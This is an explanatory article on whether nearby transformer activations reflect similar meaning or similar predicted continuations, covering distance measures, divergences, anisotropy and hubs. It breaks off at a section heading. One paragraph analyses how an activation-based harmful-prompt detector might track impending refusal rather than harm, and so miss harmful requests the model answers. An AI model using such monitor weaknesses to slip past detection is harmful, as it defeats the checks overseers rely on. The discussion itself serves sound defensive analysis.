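# Do Neighbourhoods in Transformer Activation Space Track Semantic Similarity or Shared Continuations?

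## What a neighbourhood in activation space is, and two accounts of it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector for each token position at every layer. This vector is the position's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Its neighbourhood is the k points nearest to it among activations collected from other texts.

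Researchers use neighbourhoods to cluster activations and name the clusters after concepts, to find the texts nearest to a given one, and to flag a prompt as suspicious when its activation lies far from ordinary ones. They usually assume that nearby activations come from texts with similar meanings. A rival account is that two activations are close when the model gives similar probabilities to the text that follows, whatever the texts are about. Much ordinary text fits both accounts, and the evidence varies with the layer, the distance measure and the length of the following text.

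### From a sentence to a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer architecture with the words "Thanks for all the". The model here is decoder-only, meaning that the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

Each word is first converted to its index in the vocabulary, which gives 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224 in the textbook's example. An embedding matrix holds one row per vocabulary entry, and the model copies row 2224 for "the". In the simplest designs, it then adds a vector that encodes the word's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position to which every layer adds its output.

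Each layer makes two additions. Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors from the current position and earlier ones, so that information about "Thanks" can reach the position of "the". A feedforward network then transforms the vector at that position alone. With x for the activation, a for the output of attention, f for the output of the feedforward network and l for the layer,

x(l) = x(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l).

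A model stacks a dozen to a hundred or so of these layers. After the last one it normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of the activation with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. A softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), summed over all tokens j.

If the logit of "fish" is two units above that of "help", the model assigns "fish" about 7.4 times the probability of "help", since e² ≈ 7.4.

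The activation at "the" represents different things at different layers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones, because the model is trained to predict that token from the final vector. A context therefore has a separate neighbourhood at each layer, and these neighbourhoods can differ completely.

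A context also has a different neighbourhood in each collection of texts. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran six models on 1,024 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, and kept the final activation at the last position of each passage. Each context therefore has 1,023 candidate neighbours. A collection of that size probably contains no paraphrase of any given passage, and the nearest neighbour may not be very near. The neighbourhood also depends on the choice of distance, because Euclidean distance and the angle between vectors can rank the same candidates differently.

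### Input embeddings, activations and unembedding rows

Talk of "embedding space" often slides between three sets of vectors.

Input embeddings are the rows of the embedding matrix, one for each vocabulary entry. An entry's row is the same in every text, so "bank" starts from the same row in a passage about a river as in a financial report.

An activation is specific to a text, a position and a layer. In a decoder-only model, it depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Jurafsky and Martin give two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" and "because it was too wide". A reader takes "it" to mean the chicken in the first and the road in the second. The tokens up to and including "it" are the same in both, so the model computes the same activations there at every layer, and the distance between the two "it" vectors is zero despite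 the difference in meaning.

Each vocabulary entry has one input embedding and one unembedding row, and neither changes with the text. Many models use the same matrix for both, a practice called weight tying, so a token's input embedding and unembedding row are identical. The model still uses them differently. When the final activation at "the" aligns closely with the unembedding row of "fish", "fish" is a likely next word, but this does not imply that "the" and "fish" have similar meanings.

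The two rival accounts concern distances between activations. There is plenty of evidence that the input embeddings of "cat" and "dog" lie close together, but it does not establish how the activations of whole contexts are arranged.

### The two accounts as testable claims

According to the semantic account, the more alike two contexts are in meaning or topic, the closer their activations lie at a given layer and under a given distance measure. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses this account in a method for detecting harmful prompts. It treats angular distance, the angle between two vectors regardless of their length, as a faithful measure of "semantic divergence".

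The continuation account holds that two activations lie closer together the more similar the probabilities of the text that follows them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, give the basic reason for expecting this at the last layer. Training adjusts the final activation to pick out the correct next token from the other candidates. This objective does not directly reward a summary of what the passage is about so far.

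We can compare the two accounts by scoring every pair of contexts on three measures: the distance between their activations, how similar their meanings are, and how similar their continuations are. If the semantic account is right, then among pairs with equally similar continuations, those with more similar meanings should have closer activations. If the continuation account is right, then among pairs with equally similar meanings, those with more similar continuations should have closer activations. Both trends can hold at once, in which case we need to measure how large each one is and at which layers.

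Before the first layer, an activation contains only the current token's embedding and, in some designs, its position. Any two contexts that end in "was" therefore have nearly the same activation there, whatever they mean and whatever follows, so neither account describes this stage. Traces of this persist in later layers, so a test that doesn't control for the current token may attribute its effect to meaning or continuation. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for activations of different tokens in ordered text, angular distance had no correlation with differences in prediction in early layers and a clear positive correlation in later ones.

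At the last layer, the prediction is a function of the activation, so identical activations give identical next-token probabilities. This guarantees only half of the continuation account, because two activations can give nearly identical probabilities and still lie far apart if they differ along directions that barely change the relative scores of the tokens. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined eighteen models and estimated that, on prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region most closely tied to the next token has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. The remaining dimensions could arrange contexts by topic, or by anything else, without much effect on the next word.

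### How far ahead the continuation reaches

"What comes next" can mean the next token, a few tokens, or the whole future of the text. The next-token distribution is the easiest to obtain, because the softmax outputs it in full. For a stretch of several tokens the model's probability is a product, with each token conditional on those before it:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | context) = P(x₁ | context) · P(x₂ | context, x₁) · P(x₃ | context, x₁, x₂).

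A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ possible three-token continuations, so researchers sample continuations instead of listing them. The distribution over all future tokens is an idealisation that they can approach only in small artificial languages.

If two contexts give the same distribution over a long run of next tokens, they also give the same distribution over any shorter run, because summing over the later tokens recovers the distribution of the earlier ones. Two contexts can still agree over a short horizon and differ over a longer one. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, never shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because the divergence over H + 1 tokens equals the divergence over H tokens plus the average divergence for the added token, which is never negative.

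The activation after the last layer feeds only the unembedding at its own position, so its training signal concerns only the next token. Activations from earlier layers also feed into attention at later positions, so training favours carrying information in them that becomes useful, say, fifty tokens later. Some of this information remains after the last layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a component stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

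Some experimental evidence suggests that a single activation vector carries both information that affects the output immediately and information that affects it later. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and disturbed the remaining directions with the largest variance, which changed the output at once. Disturbing the next group in order of variance changed the output only several tokens later. The boundary between the groups depends on the prompts used to compute the variance, so it is not a fixed property of a model. Still, a distance computed over all dimensions combines differences that affect the output immediately with those that affect it later.

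The two accounts start to converge at the longest horizon. Zhang and colleagues begin with a philosophical theory that the meaning of a sentence is the set of conditions under which it is true. Nobody can list those conditions, so the paper uses the distribution of continuations as a substitute. If that substitute is acceptable, the continuation account with an unlimited horizon becomes a semantic account. The two accounts still differ on translations. An English sentence and its French equivalent have the same meaning, but the text that follows them will mostly be in different languages, so its tokens will differ at every horizon.

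### Four kinds of context pair

The two accounts disagree about particular pairs of contexts. The most useful pair comes from Zhang and colleagues. One passage is "the merger was approved, and the CEO said the deal was", and the other is "the patient was stable, and the surgeon said the procedure was". Both are about to continue with "done", "complete" or "successful", though one concerns a company and the other an operation. The table compares the merger passage with four others. The surgery passage ending in "procedure was" comes from the same paper, and the other three are made up for comparison.

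| | Similar next word | Different next word |
|---|---|---|
| **Same topic** | A takeover: "…the chairman said the sale was". Semantic account: close. Continuation account: close. | The same merger: "…the CEO said the new company's name was". Semantic account: close. Continuation account: far. |
| **Different topic** | The operation: "…the surgeon said the procedure was". Semantic account: far. Continuation account: close. | The operation: "…the surgeon said the patient's name was". Semantic account: far. Continuation account: far. |

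We can decide between the two accounts by checking whether the merger passage lies nearer to the new company's name, as the semantic account requires, or to the surgeon's procedure, as the continuation account requires. The takeover and the patient's name cannot be used to tell the accounts apart.

The merger and surgery pair would be weak evidence by itself. Zhang and colleagues offer it as an illustration and say only that the two final activations "may become close". If they did, the cause could be the shared word "was" and the shared frame ("and the … said the … was"). Every context in the table therefore ends in "was" after a report of somebody's words, which keeps the current token constant across the comparison and the grammar roughly constant.

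Which cell a pair falls into also depends on the horizon. The surgery passage counts as having a similar continuation only for the next word or so. Two sentences later, one text will mention shareholders and the other a ward, which moves the pair into the cell where both accounts predict a large distance. Over long horizons, few pairs remain in the two informative cells, because the topic of a text shows in what follows it. A recipe and a match report on the same website may both end in the same long copyright notice, so that they differ in topic but share a continuation for a hundred tokens. Translated passages can share a topic but have different continuations. These pairs are unusual, and a result that rests on copyright notices may not carry over to prose.

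### Why the accounts are hard to separate

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) first lists meaning and distribution as separate respects in which a language might have structure, then connects them. It says that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds "roughly to the amount of difference in their environments" (quoted in Jurafsky and Martin). For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both occur near "eye" and "examined". J. R. Firth made a similar proposal in the same decade, and the idea is now known as the distributional hypothesis. A reader who has never met the word "ongchoi" but sees it sautéed with garlic, served over rice and described as having leaves will correctly guess that it is a vegetable like spinach.

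Word2vec, a program from 2013, turned the hypothesis into a training method. It learns to distinguish words that occur near a target word from words drawn at random. Given "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it moves the vector for "apricot" towards the one for "jam" and away from those of random words such as "Tolstoy". It keeps two vectors per word, one for its use as a target and one for its use as context, much as a transformer without weight tying keeps an input embedding and an unembedding row. It receives no information about meaning, yet the neighbours of "sweet" are words like "honey", "candy" and "chocolate".

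Which words a method treats as similar depends on how much surrounding text it uses. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were words from the same books: "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". "Semantic similarity" can mean either being the same kind of thing or belonging to the same topic, and this ambiguity is a problem for the semantic account even without transformers. Coffee and a cup are closely related but not alike, so a test that uses topic labels may disagree with one that uses human ratings of similarity.

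The classical hypothesis concerns words and the text on both sides of them, while the continuation account concerns whole contexts and only the text that follows. The link between meaning and distribution still carries over. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Contexts about plants gathered in one region and contexts about animals in another, although the training data recorded only which subjects may follow which attribute. "The organism that grows roots is" and "the organism that has green leaves is" lie together because the same words can complete them. They are also alike in meaning, so the semantic and continuation clusters coincide on data like these.

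The connection is less direct in longer texts. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, describe shared next words as a bridge between contexts. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" can continue with "beaches" or "restaurants", and so can sentences about many other cities. But a context of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice in a training corpus, so it appears with only one next word, and few long contexts are linked this way. If long contexts still cluster by meaning, counts of shared next words cannot fully explain the clustering.

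A plain correlation is therefore weak evidence for either account. Suppose that, across a sample of pairs, similarity of meaning correlates at 0.6 with similarity of continuation, and closeness of activations correlates at 0.7 with similarity of continuation but has no further link to meaning. Closeness will then correlate with meaning at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a researcher who measured only meaning would report moderate support for the semantic account. Likewise, if closeness were linked to continuation only through meaning, a researcher who measured only continuation would find support for the continuation account. To distinguish the accounts, researchers have to hold one kind of similarity fixed while the other varies, or build languages in which items can be similar in one way but not the other.

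### What depends on the answer

A cluster that contains the merger passage, the surgery passage and a passage about finished homework could form because all three describe something completed, or only because all three make "done" a likely next word. Two more contexts would help to decide whether "completion" is the right label. "That is easier said than" leads to "done" without describing anything complete. "The last tile went onto the roof on Friday, and the crew drove" describes a completed job but leads to "home" or "away". If the proverb falls inside the cluster and the roof passage falls outside, the label is wrong, and adding the cluster's average vector to a model's activations to make it write about finished projects may do little more than make it write "done" more often.

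Few published clusters come with such a check, but *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) includes a partial one. It plots the eleven top-ranked clusters from a search for structure in a language model, coloring the points once by current token and once by next token. Colouring by current token showed clear patterns in all eleven. Colouring by next token showed some clustering of its own in two, one around the word "such" and one around the letter "B". Neither colouring tests for meaning, but a reader could easily name most of these clusters after a concept from a handful of examples, even though the current token already accounts for much of their shape.

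The distinction has a more practical consequence for the detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, which uses the activation at the last token of a prompt. In a model tuned for conversation, the text that follows that token is the start of the reply. If angles there depend more on continuation than on meaning, the detector may be picking up that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful. The model refuses most harmful prompts, so either signal would identify them. But a detector that relies on refusal could miss a harmful request that the model is about to comply with, which is the case it most needs to catch.

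## How proximity, meaning and continuation are measured

Researchers measure the distance between activations, the similarity of continuations and the similarity of meanings in several ways, and their choice of measures can affect whether neighbourhoods appear to track meaning or shared continuations.

### Distance between two activations

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For activations x and y,

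d(x, y) = √Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over all dimensions i.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the vectors:

cos θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and θ is the angle between x and y. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Angular distance is θ itself and cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, so both put neighbours in the same order.

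Take the point (3, 4) and two candidate neighbours, (6, 8) and (4, 3). By angle, the nearest is (6, 8), which lies in exactly the same direction but 5 units away. By Euclidean distance it is (4, 3), which is 1.4 units away at an angle of 16 degrees. An identity connects the two measures:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ.

If all vectors have the same length, the two measures rank neighbours identically, so any disagreement comes from differences in length. After the last layer, there is a good reason to prefer the angle, because the normalisation before the unembedding removes the vector's length, so length does not affect the predicted probabilities. In earlier layers length still matters, because adding a vector of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

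The model's behaviour does not favour either measure. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that one could apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and leave every output unchanged. Stretching one dimension a hundredfold in this way would give most contexts new neighbours without changing any prediction. Distances between activations therefore depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce. Whether training determines the cosines at all is a theoretical question.

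### Comparing whole neighbourhoods

To compare neighbourhoods in two spaces A and B, let N_A(i) be the k nearest neighbours of context i in A, and N_B(i) its k nearest neighbours in B. A could be layer 20 under angular distance and B a set of similarity scores. The k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours in common over n contexts:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) used this measure with cosine distance, k = 10 and 2,048 web texts. Two unrelated spaces would overlap by about 0.5% (10/2,047). For one article about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. The article's neighbours at layer 10 included a baking quiz and a report of a Swedish prosecution, and many of the ten ended with an invitation to follow somebody on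 Twitter. The layer does not appear to group these texts by topic, but we can't tell from this list whether it groups them by surface form or by continuation, because such an ending determines the most recent tokens and also narrows what is likely to come next.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all pairs instead of only the nearest. It takes the table of pairwise similarities in each space and correlates the entries above the diagonal:

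r = corr( S_A(i, j), S_B(i, j) ), over all pairs with i < j.

The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and B need not consist of vectors. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to 5,000 nouns in *From Associations to Activations*, sampling 500,000 of the about 12.5 million possible pairs. The number of pairs exaggerates the amount of evidence because each noun appears in thousands of the possible pairs. A significance test should therefore shuffle the items rather than the pairs.

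Nearest-neighbour overlap measures neighbourhoods more directly than RSA does. RSA weights every pair equally, and most pairs are far apart, so the correlation can be high even when the neighbourhoods are quite different. Schiekiera and colleagues compared activations with similarities from two word-association tasks. The RSA correlation was 0.43 for one task and 0.18 for the other, but the overlaps for the five nearest neighbours were 0.20 and 0.18.

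### Likeness of continuation

For next-token distributions p and q, KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over all tokens i.

Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence. Mudarisov and colleagues used the directed version, while *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* used a symmetric version, which combines the two directions. KL is very sensitive to tokens that have almost no probability in one distribution. A token with probability 0.01 in p and one in a billion in q adds 0.16 nats to the divergence, even though it is unlikely in both.

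Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Under JSD, the same token adds about 0.0035 nats. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses JSD to compare a model's provisional predictions at intermediate layers with its final ones. It suggests that KL gave inconsistent results there because KL is asymmetric and numerically unstable. JSD reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when the two distributions have no tokens in common, so it can't rank pairs that are all very different. Picozzi instead uses the Fisher–Rao distance, 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is also bounded.

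A cruder measure is the share of tokens that appear in both top-k lists. It ignores the probabilities, so two contexts can count as a perfect match even if one gives "done" 90% and the other gives it 10%. All these measures treat tokens as unrelated symbols. If one context leads almost certainly to "done" and another to "finished", their divergence is close to the maximum, even though a reader would call the continuations equivalent.

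Any of these measures can use either the final prediction or a provisional one, obtained by applying the unembedding to an intermediate layer (the "logit lens"). *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) computes three quantities at every layer: cosine distance between activations, cosine distance between the projected logits, and KL divergence between the resulting distributions. Cosine is a flawed measure for logits because adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine but not the probabilities. A large enough constant brings the cosine similarity close to 1.

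For longer horizons, researchers sample. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, generate n continuations from each of two contexts u and v, then score all 2n of them after both contexts. With M_u(t) for the geometric mean of the token probabilities of continuation t after u, the distance is

d(u, v) ≈ (1/2n) Σ |ln M_u(t) − ln M_v(t)|.

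If a continuation has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token after the merger passage and −2.6 after the surgery passage, it contributes 0.6 to the sum. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 samples per context were enough to approximate the distances.

Because the KL divergence is averaged per token, a distance over 5 tokens is not comparable with one over 50. By the fortieth token, both contexts have been followed by the same 39 tokens, and the model's predictions for the two have often converged. The average can therefore shrink as the horizon grows, although the total KL divergence cannot.

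### Likeness of meaning

The most direct evidence about meaning comes from people who read two sentences and score their similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen similarity measures against three collections of such scores, and against yes-or-no labels for paraphrase and for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The texts are short and mostly English, whereas a language model's context may run to hundreds of tokens and stop mid-sentence. It is unclear how a rater should score two passages that both break off at "was". Entailment labels are cruder than similarity scores, because Parupudi's scoring gives zero to both contradictory and unrelated sentences.

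WordNet, a hand-built database of English, arranges nouns in a hierarchy of kinds, in which a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal. Fewer steps between two entries means greater similarity. This measure places "surgeon" closer to "plumber" than to "scalpel", so it captures similarity of kind but not of topic. It also applies only to words, not to passages.

Word associations capture looser connections. Schiekiera and colleagues collected them from eight language models in two ways. In free association, a model names five words in response to a cue, 126 times per cue. In forced choice, it picks the two words most related to the cue from a list of 16, and 313 such lists cover the whole vocabulary. Two cues count as similar if they attract similar responses. Free answers spread over an open vocabulary, so many pairs of cues have few responses in common and their similarity is mostly noise.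 Forced choice makes the responses comparable. Both tasks have another problem here, because a model's answer is itself a prediction of what follows a prompt, unlike an association from a human volunteer.

A sentence encoder is a network trained to give paraphrases nearby vectors, so it can score the similarity of any two passages automatically. But encoders also learn from the statistics of text, and some, such as E5-Mistral, start out as ordinary language models. If an encoder's similarity scores match those computed from a related model's activations, the reason may be the models' shared origin. Older word vectors such as FastText raise a similar doubt, because they measure distributional similarity, which is not an independent measure of meaning.

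Topic labels are easy to obtain, but a label such as "medicine" covers both an operation and a dispute over a hospital bill. Topic also predicts how a text continues over long spans. Translations keep meaning fixed while changing nearly every token. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used 1,012 sentences in ten languages in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. But parallel sentences show only whether two texts have the same meaning, not how similar their meanings are, and the language itself strongly affects the activations.

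Liu and colleagues offer their continuation distance as a measure of meaning and report that it agrees well with human judgements. It may be useful elsewhere, but using it to represent meaning in a test of the two accounts would be circular, because it is itself based on continuations.

### Separating continuation from meaning

The cleanest method is to compare matched pairs of contexts, such as the merger and surgery passages, that differ in either meaning or continuation but not both. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* builds its pairs on words with several senses. Two contexts that end in "bank", one about a river and the other about savings, have the same current token but different meanings. Such a pair does not isolate meaning, however, because the two senses also lead to different next words.

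Holding the current token fixed removes the most obvious confound. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* took sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages and ended every passage with a full stop, so the final activations all came from the same token. For comparison, it also used the fourth token from the end, which varies. Another control shuffled the words before the full stop, which preserves the vocabulary, and with it much of the topic, but destroys the sentence. Results at full stops may not carry over to the middle of a sentence, because at a full stop the model has to predict how a new sentence will begin.

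On natural text, where matched pairs are scarce, researchers can use partial correlation. Let d be the distance between activations, c the difference in continuation and m the difference in meaning. The correlation of d with c, holding m fixed, is

r(dc·m) = (r(dc) − r(dm) r(cm)) / √((1 − r(dm)²)(1 − r(cm)²)).

This equals the correlation between what remains of d and what remains of c after subtracting the best straight-line prediction of each from m.

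Suppose that distance correlates at 0.5 with continuation and at 0.4 with meaning, and that these two correlate at 0.6 with each other. Then

- for continuation, holding meaning fixed: (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6) / √(0.84 × 0.64) = 0.26 / 0.733 ≈ 0.35;
- for meaning, holding continuation fixed: (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.10 / 0.693 ≈ 0.14.

The raw correlations look similar, but the partial correlations differ. Based on the squared partial correlations, continuation accounts for about 13% of the variation in distance that meaning leaves unexplained, while meaning accounts for about 2% of the variation that continuation leaves unexplained.

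The 0.6 is invented, and the real figure depends on the texts. In one estimate, Picozzi compared distances between next-token distributions, averaged across models, with distances from a sentence encoder. On prompts where the next token answers a factual question, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.44, which fell to 0.23 after controlling for the surface form of the text.

Measurement error can badly distort a partial correlation. If closeness depends only on meaning, with a correlation of 0.6, and meaning correlates at 0.7 with continuation, then closeness correlates at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with continuation. The partial correlation for continuation, controlling for meaning, is correctly zero. But if meaning is measured by a noisy score that correlates at 0.7 with true meaning, the score correlates at 0.42 with closeness and at 0.49 with continuation, and both partial correlations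 are 0.27. A purely semantic space would then appear to track meaning and continuation equally. In practice, this error favours the continuation account, because the softmax gives the next-token distribution exactly, while every measure of meaning is rough. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how reliable the meaning scores are.

Two refinements are common. Holmström and colleagues compute the partial correlation on ranks, so they don't have to assume that the relationships are linear. Schiekiera and colleagues use a regression that predicts the similarity of two activations from five other similarity scores at once. They fit it on 80% of the words and test it on pairs formed from the remaining 20%, so a score counts only if it improves predictions for words the regression has not seen.

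### Crowded directions

In many models, a cosine similarity of 0.95 is unremarkable for two texts picked at random. Kawin Ethayarajh found in 2019 that the activations of BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues measured it in 21 newer models and found that random pairs had average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they studied most closely. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports values of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for three code models, even at the layer where each model's activations are most spread out.

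Not every model shows the cone. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between different prompts of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 for Pythia. It also reports that tokens from the same prompt become more alike over the layers of Llama, so the average cosine depends on which activations are included. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random pairs from the same model, layer and kind of text.

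Part of the crowding comes from a component that all activations share. Suppose each activation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two activations is then 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the cosine between their individual parts is zero. Centring, which subtracts the average activation from each one, reduces the cosine to zero. Euclidean distance doesn't need this correction, because the common vector cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

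Centring changes the size of cosines far more than their order. Holmström and colleagues tested its effect on a score from 0 to 1 that measures how thoroughly languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours. Across the 21 models, centring changed the score by 0.003 on average. Individual neighbours could still have changed places without affecting the score, but a shift shared by all activations does not seem to seriously threaten results based on neighbourhoods.

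Dimensions with very large variation are a more serious problem, and centring does not remove them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named them "rogue dimensions" and showed that they dominate cosine similarity. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a few in every transformer it examined, with values 10 to 100 times the median. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

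Parupudi tested how concentrated variance affects cosine similarity in nineteen models that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one of the 768 dimensions held 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten leading directions raised the average correlation between cosine and the similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. A measure that compares the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values improved the correlation by 0.05 over cosine without removing any directions. In the ten models with well-spread variance, removing the leading directions made cosine slightly worse, so those directions carried useful information.

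This correction can favour the semantic account, because Parupudi judged the directions by how well the remaining ones matched labels for meaning. A direction that is noise by that standard may still help to determine the next token. Earlier work that Parupudi cites found that removing outlier dimensions from BERT harmed the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also argues against treating anisotropy purely as a defect, and suggests that it partly reflects how transformers encode syntax. It is safer to report results both with and without the dominant directions.

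The opposite practice, keeping only the leading directions, is riskier. Researchers often do this to map activations in two dimensions. In several of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, two directions held 98% of the variance at certain layers. A classifier given only those two did no better than chance at identifying a token's language, while one given only the remaining directions was right 96 to 99% of the time. A two-dimensional map would show the languages as completely mixed, although the full activations separate them almost perfectly.

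### Token, position, frequency and length

Besides the current token, several properties of a context affect its activation without being part of its meaning or continuation. One is position. Attention heads put surplus attention on a few uninformative positions, often the first in the text, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* links the dominant dimensions directly to this pattern. Comparing an activation from one of these positions with one from an ordinary position mostly measures the difference between the two kinds of position.

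Word frequency can affect both the activations and the similarity scores. Parupudi reviews work linking the outlier dimensions to token frequency and showing that cosine is unreliable for very common words. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis separately for rare, medium and common nouns. The correlation between forced-choice similarity and activation similarity rose from 0.37 for the rarest third to 0.47 for the most common, so a study using only common words would overstate the general agreement.

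Differences in text length can dominate measurements of proximity. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measured how close activations for different programming languages lie to those for English. In Qwen2.5-Coder, at the most affected layer, the average length of the code samples in each language had a rank correlation of 0.96 with that language's closeness to English. Without checking for length, a researcher could easily have read that ordering as showing which languages most resemble English.

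### Hubs

In spaces with many dimensions, a few points often appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. This is hubness. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied it in five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 contexts of 20 words from each of three corpora, set k to 10, and counted the neighbour lists in which each item appears, N(i). Their measure of hubness is the skewness of these counts, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

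skewness = (1/n) Σ ((N(i) − μ)/σ)³.

A symmetrical spread of counts gives 0, and Nielsen and colleagues regard 3 as already high.

The first comparison was between contexts and vocabulary tokens, with one minus the predicted probability as the distance, so a context's ten nearest neighbours are its ten most likely next tokens. The number of neighbour lists each token appeared in had a skewness above 40 for every model and corpus. The hubs, the tokens that appeared in the most lists, included "the", "and" and the comma. The number of lists a hub appeared in had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with its frequency in the corpus. These hubs are harmless because common words are good guesses. On one corpus, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was another token.

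Comparing contexts with each other gives a different kind of hub. Using Euclidean distance between final activations, Nielsen and colleagues found skewness from 3.2 in OLMo to 43 in Mistral. One Mistral context appeared in 2,723 neighbour lists, compared with an average of 10. Scaling all vectors to the same length, which makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours as cosine similarity does, did not remove the hubs. The usual cause is that distances become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. A point slightly closer than most to the centre of the data is then the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them.

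Nielsen and colleagues call these hubs a nuisance because the contexts around them were mostly unrelated in meaning. A supporter of the continuation account could reply that the hub and its neighbours might still lead to similar predictions, and comparing their next-token distributions would show whether they do. Either way, a hub that appears in many neighbour lists should not count as independent evidence each time. Besides the established methods for reducing hubness, a simple precaution is to accept two contexts as neighbours only if each is on the other's list.

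The harmless hubs also make predictions look alike. "She left her keys on" and "The committee voted to reject" have little in common, but "the" is a likely next word after both. Nielsen and colleagues' counts for Pythia on one corpus imply that 540 hub tokens, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, fill about 65% of all places in the top-ten lists. Two unrelated contexts will therefore often share several likely tokens. For this reason, Liu and colleagues reject next-token comparison as a measure of meaning.

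One remedy is to divide each token's probability by its average over all contexts and take the natural logarithm, much as Schiekiera and colleagues reweight word associations to reduce the influence of very common responses. If "the" has a probability of 0.30 after some context and 0.25 on average, it scores 0.18. If "scalpel" has a probability of 0.02 against an average of 0.00001, it scores 7.6. Comparing contexts on these scores emphasises tokens that are much more likely than usual. But training rewards the model for predicting "the" as much as for any other token, so the unweighted continuation account still implies that two contexts lie close together if the model gives almost all the probability to "the" after both.

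## Theory: what next-token training implies about distances

If a model gives exactly the same next-token probabilities after two contexts, then under a mild condition its final vectors for them are identical. But nearly equal probabilities don't require nearly equal vectors, so the continuation account doesn't follow from this result. Distances depend on which of many equally good solutions training reaches.

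### Equal predictions

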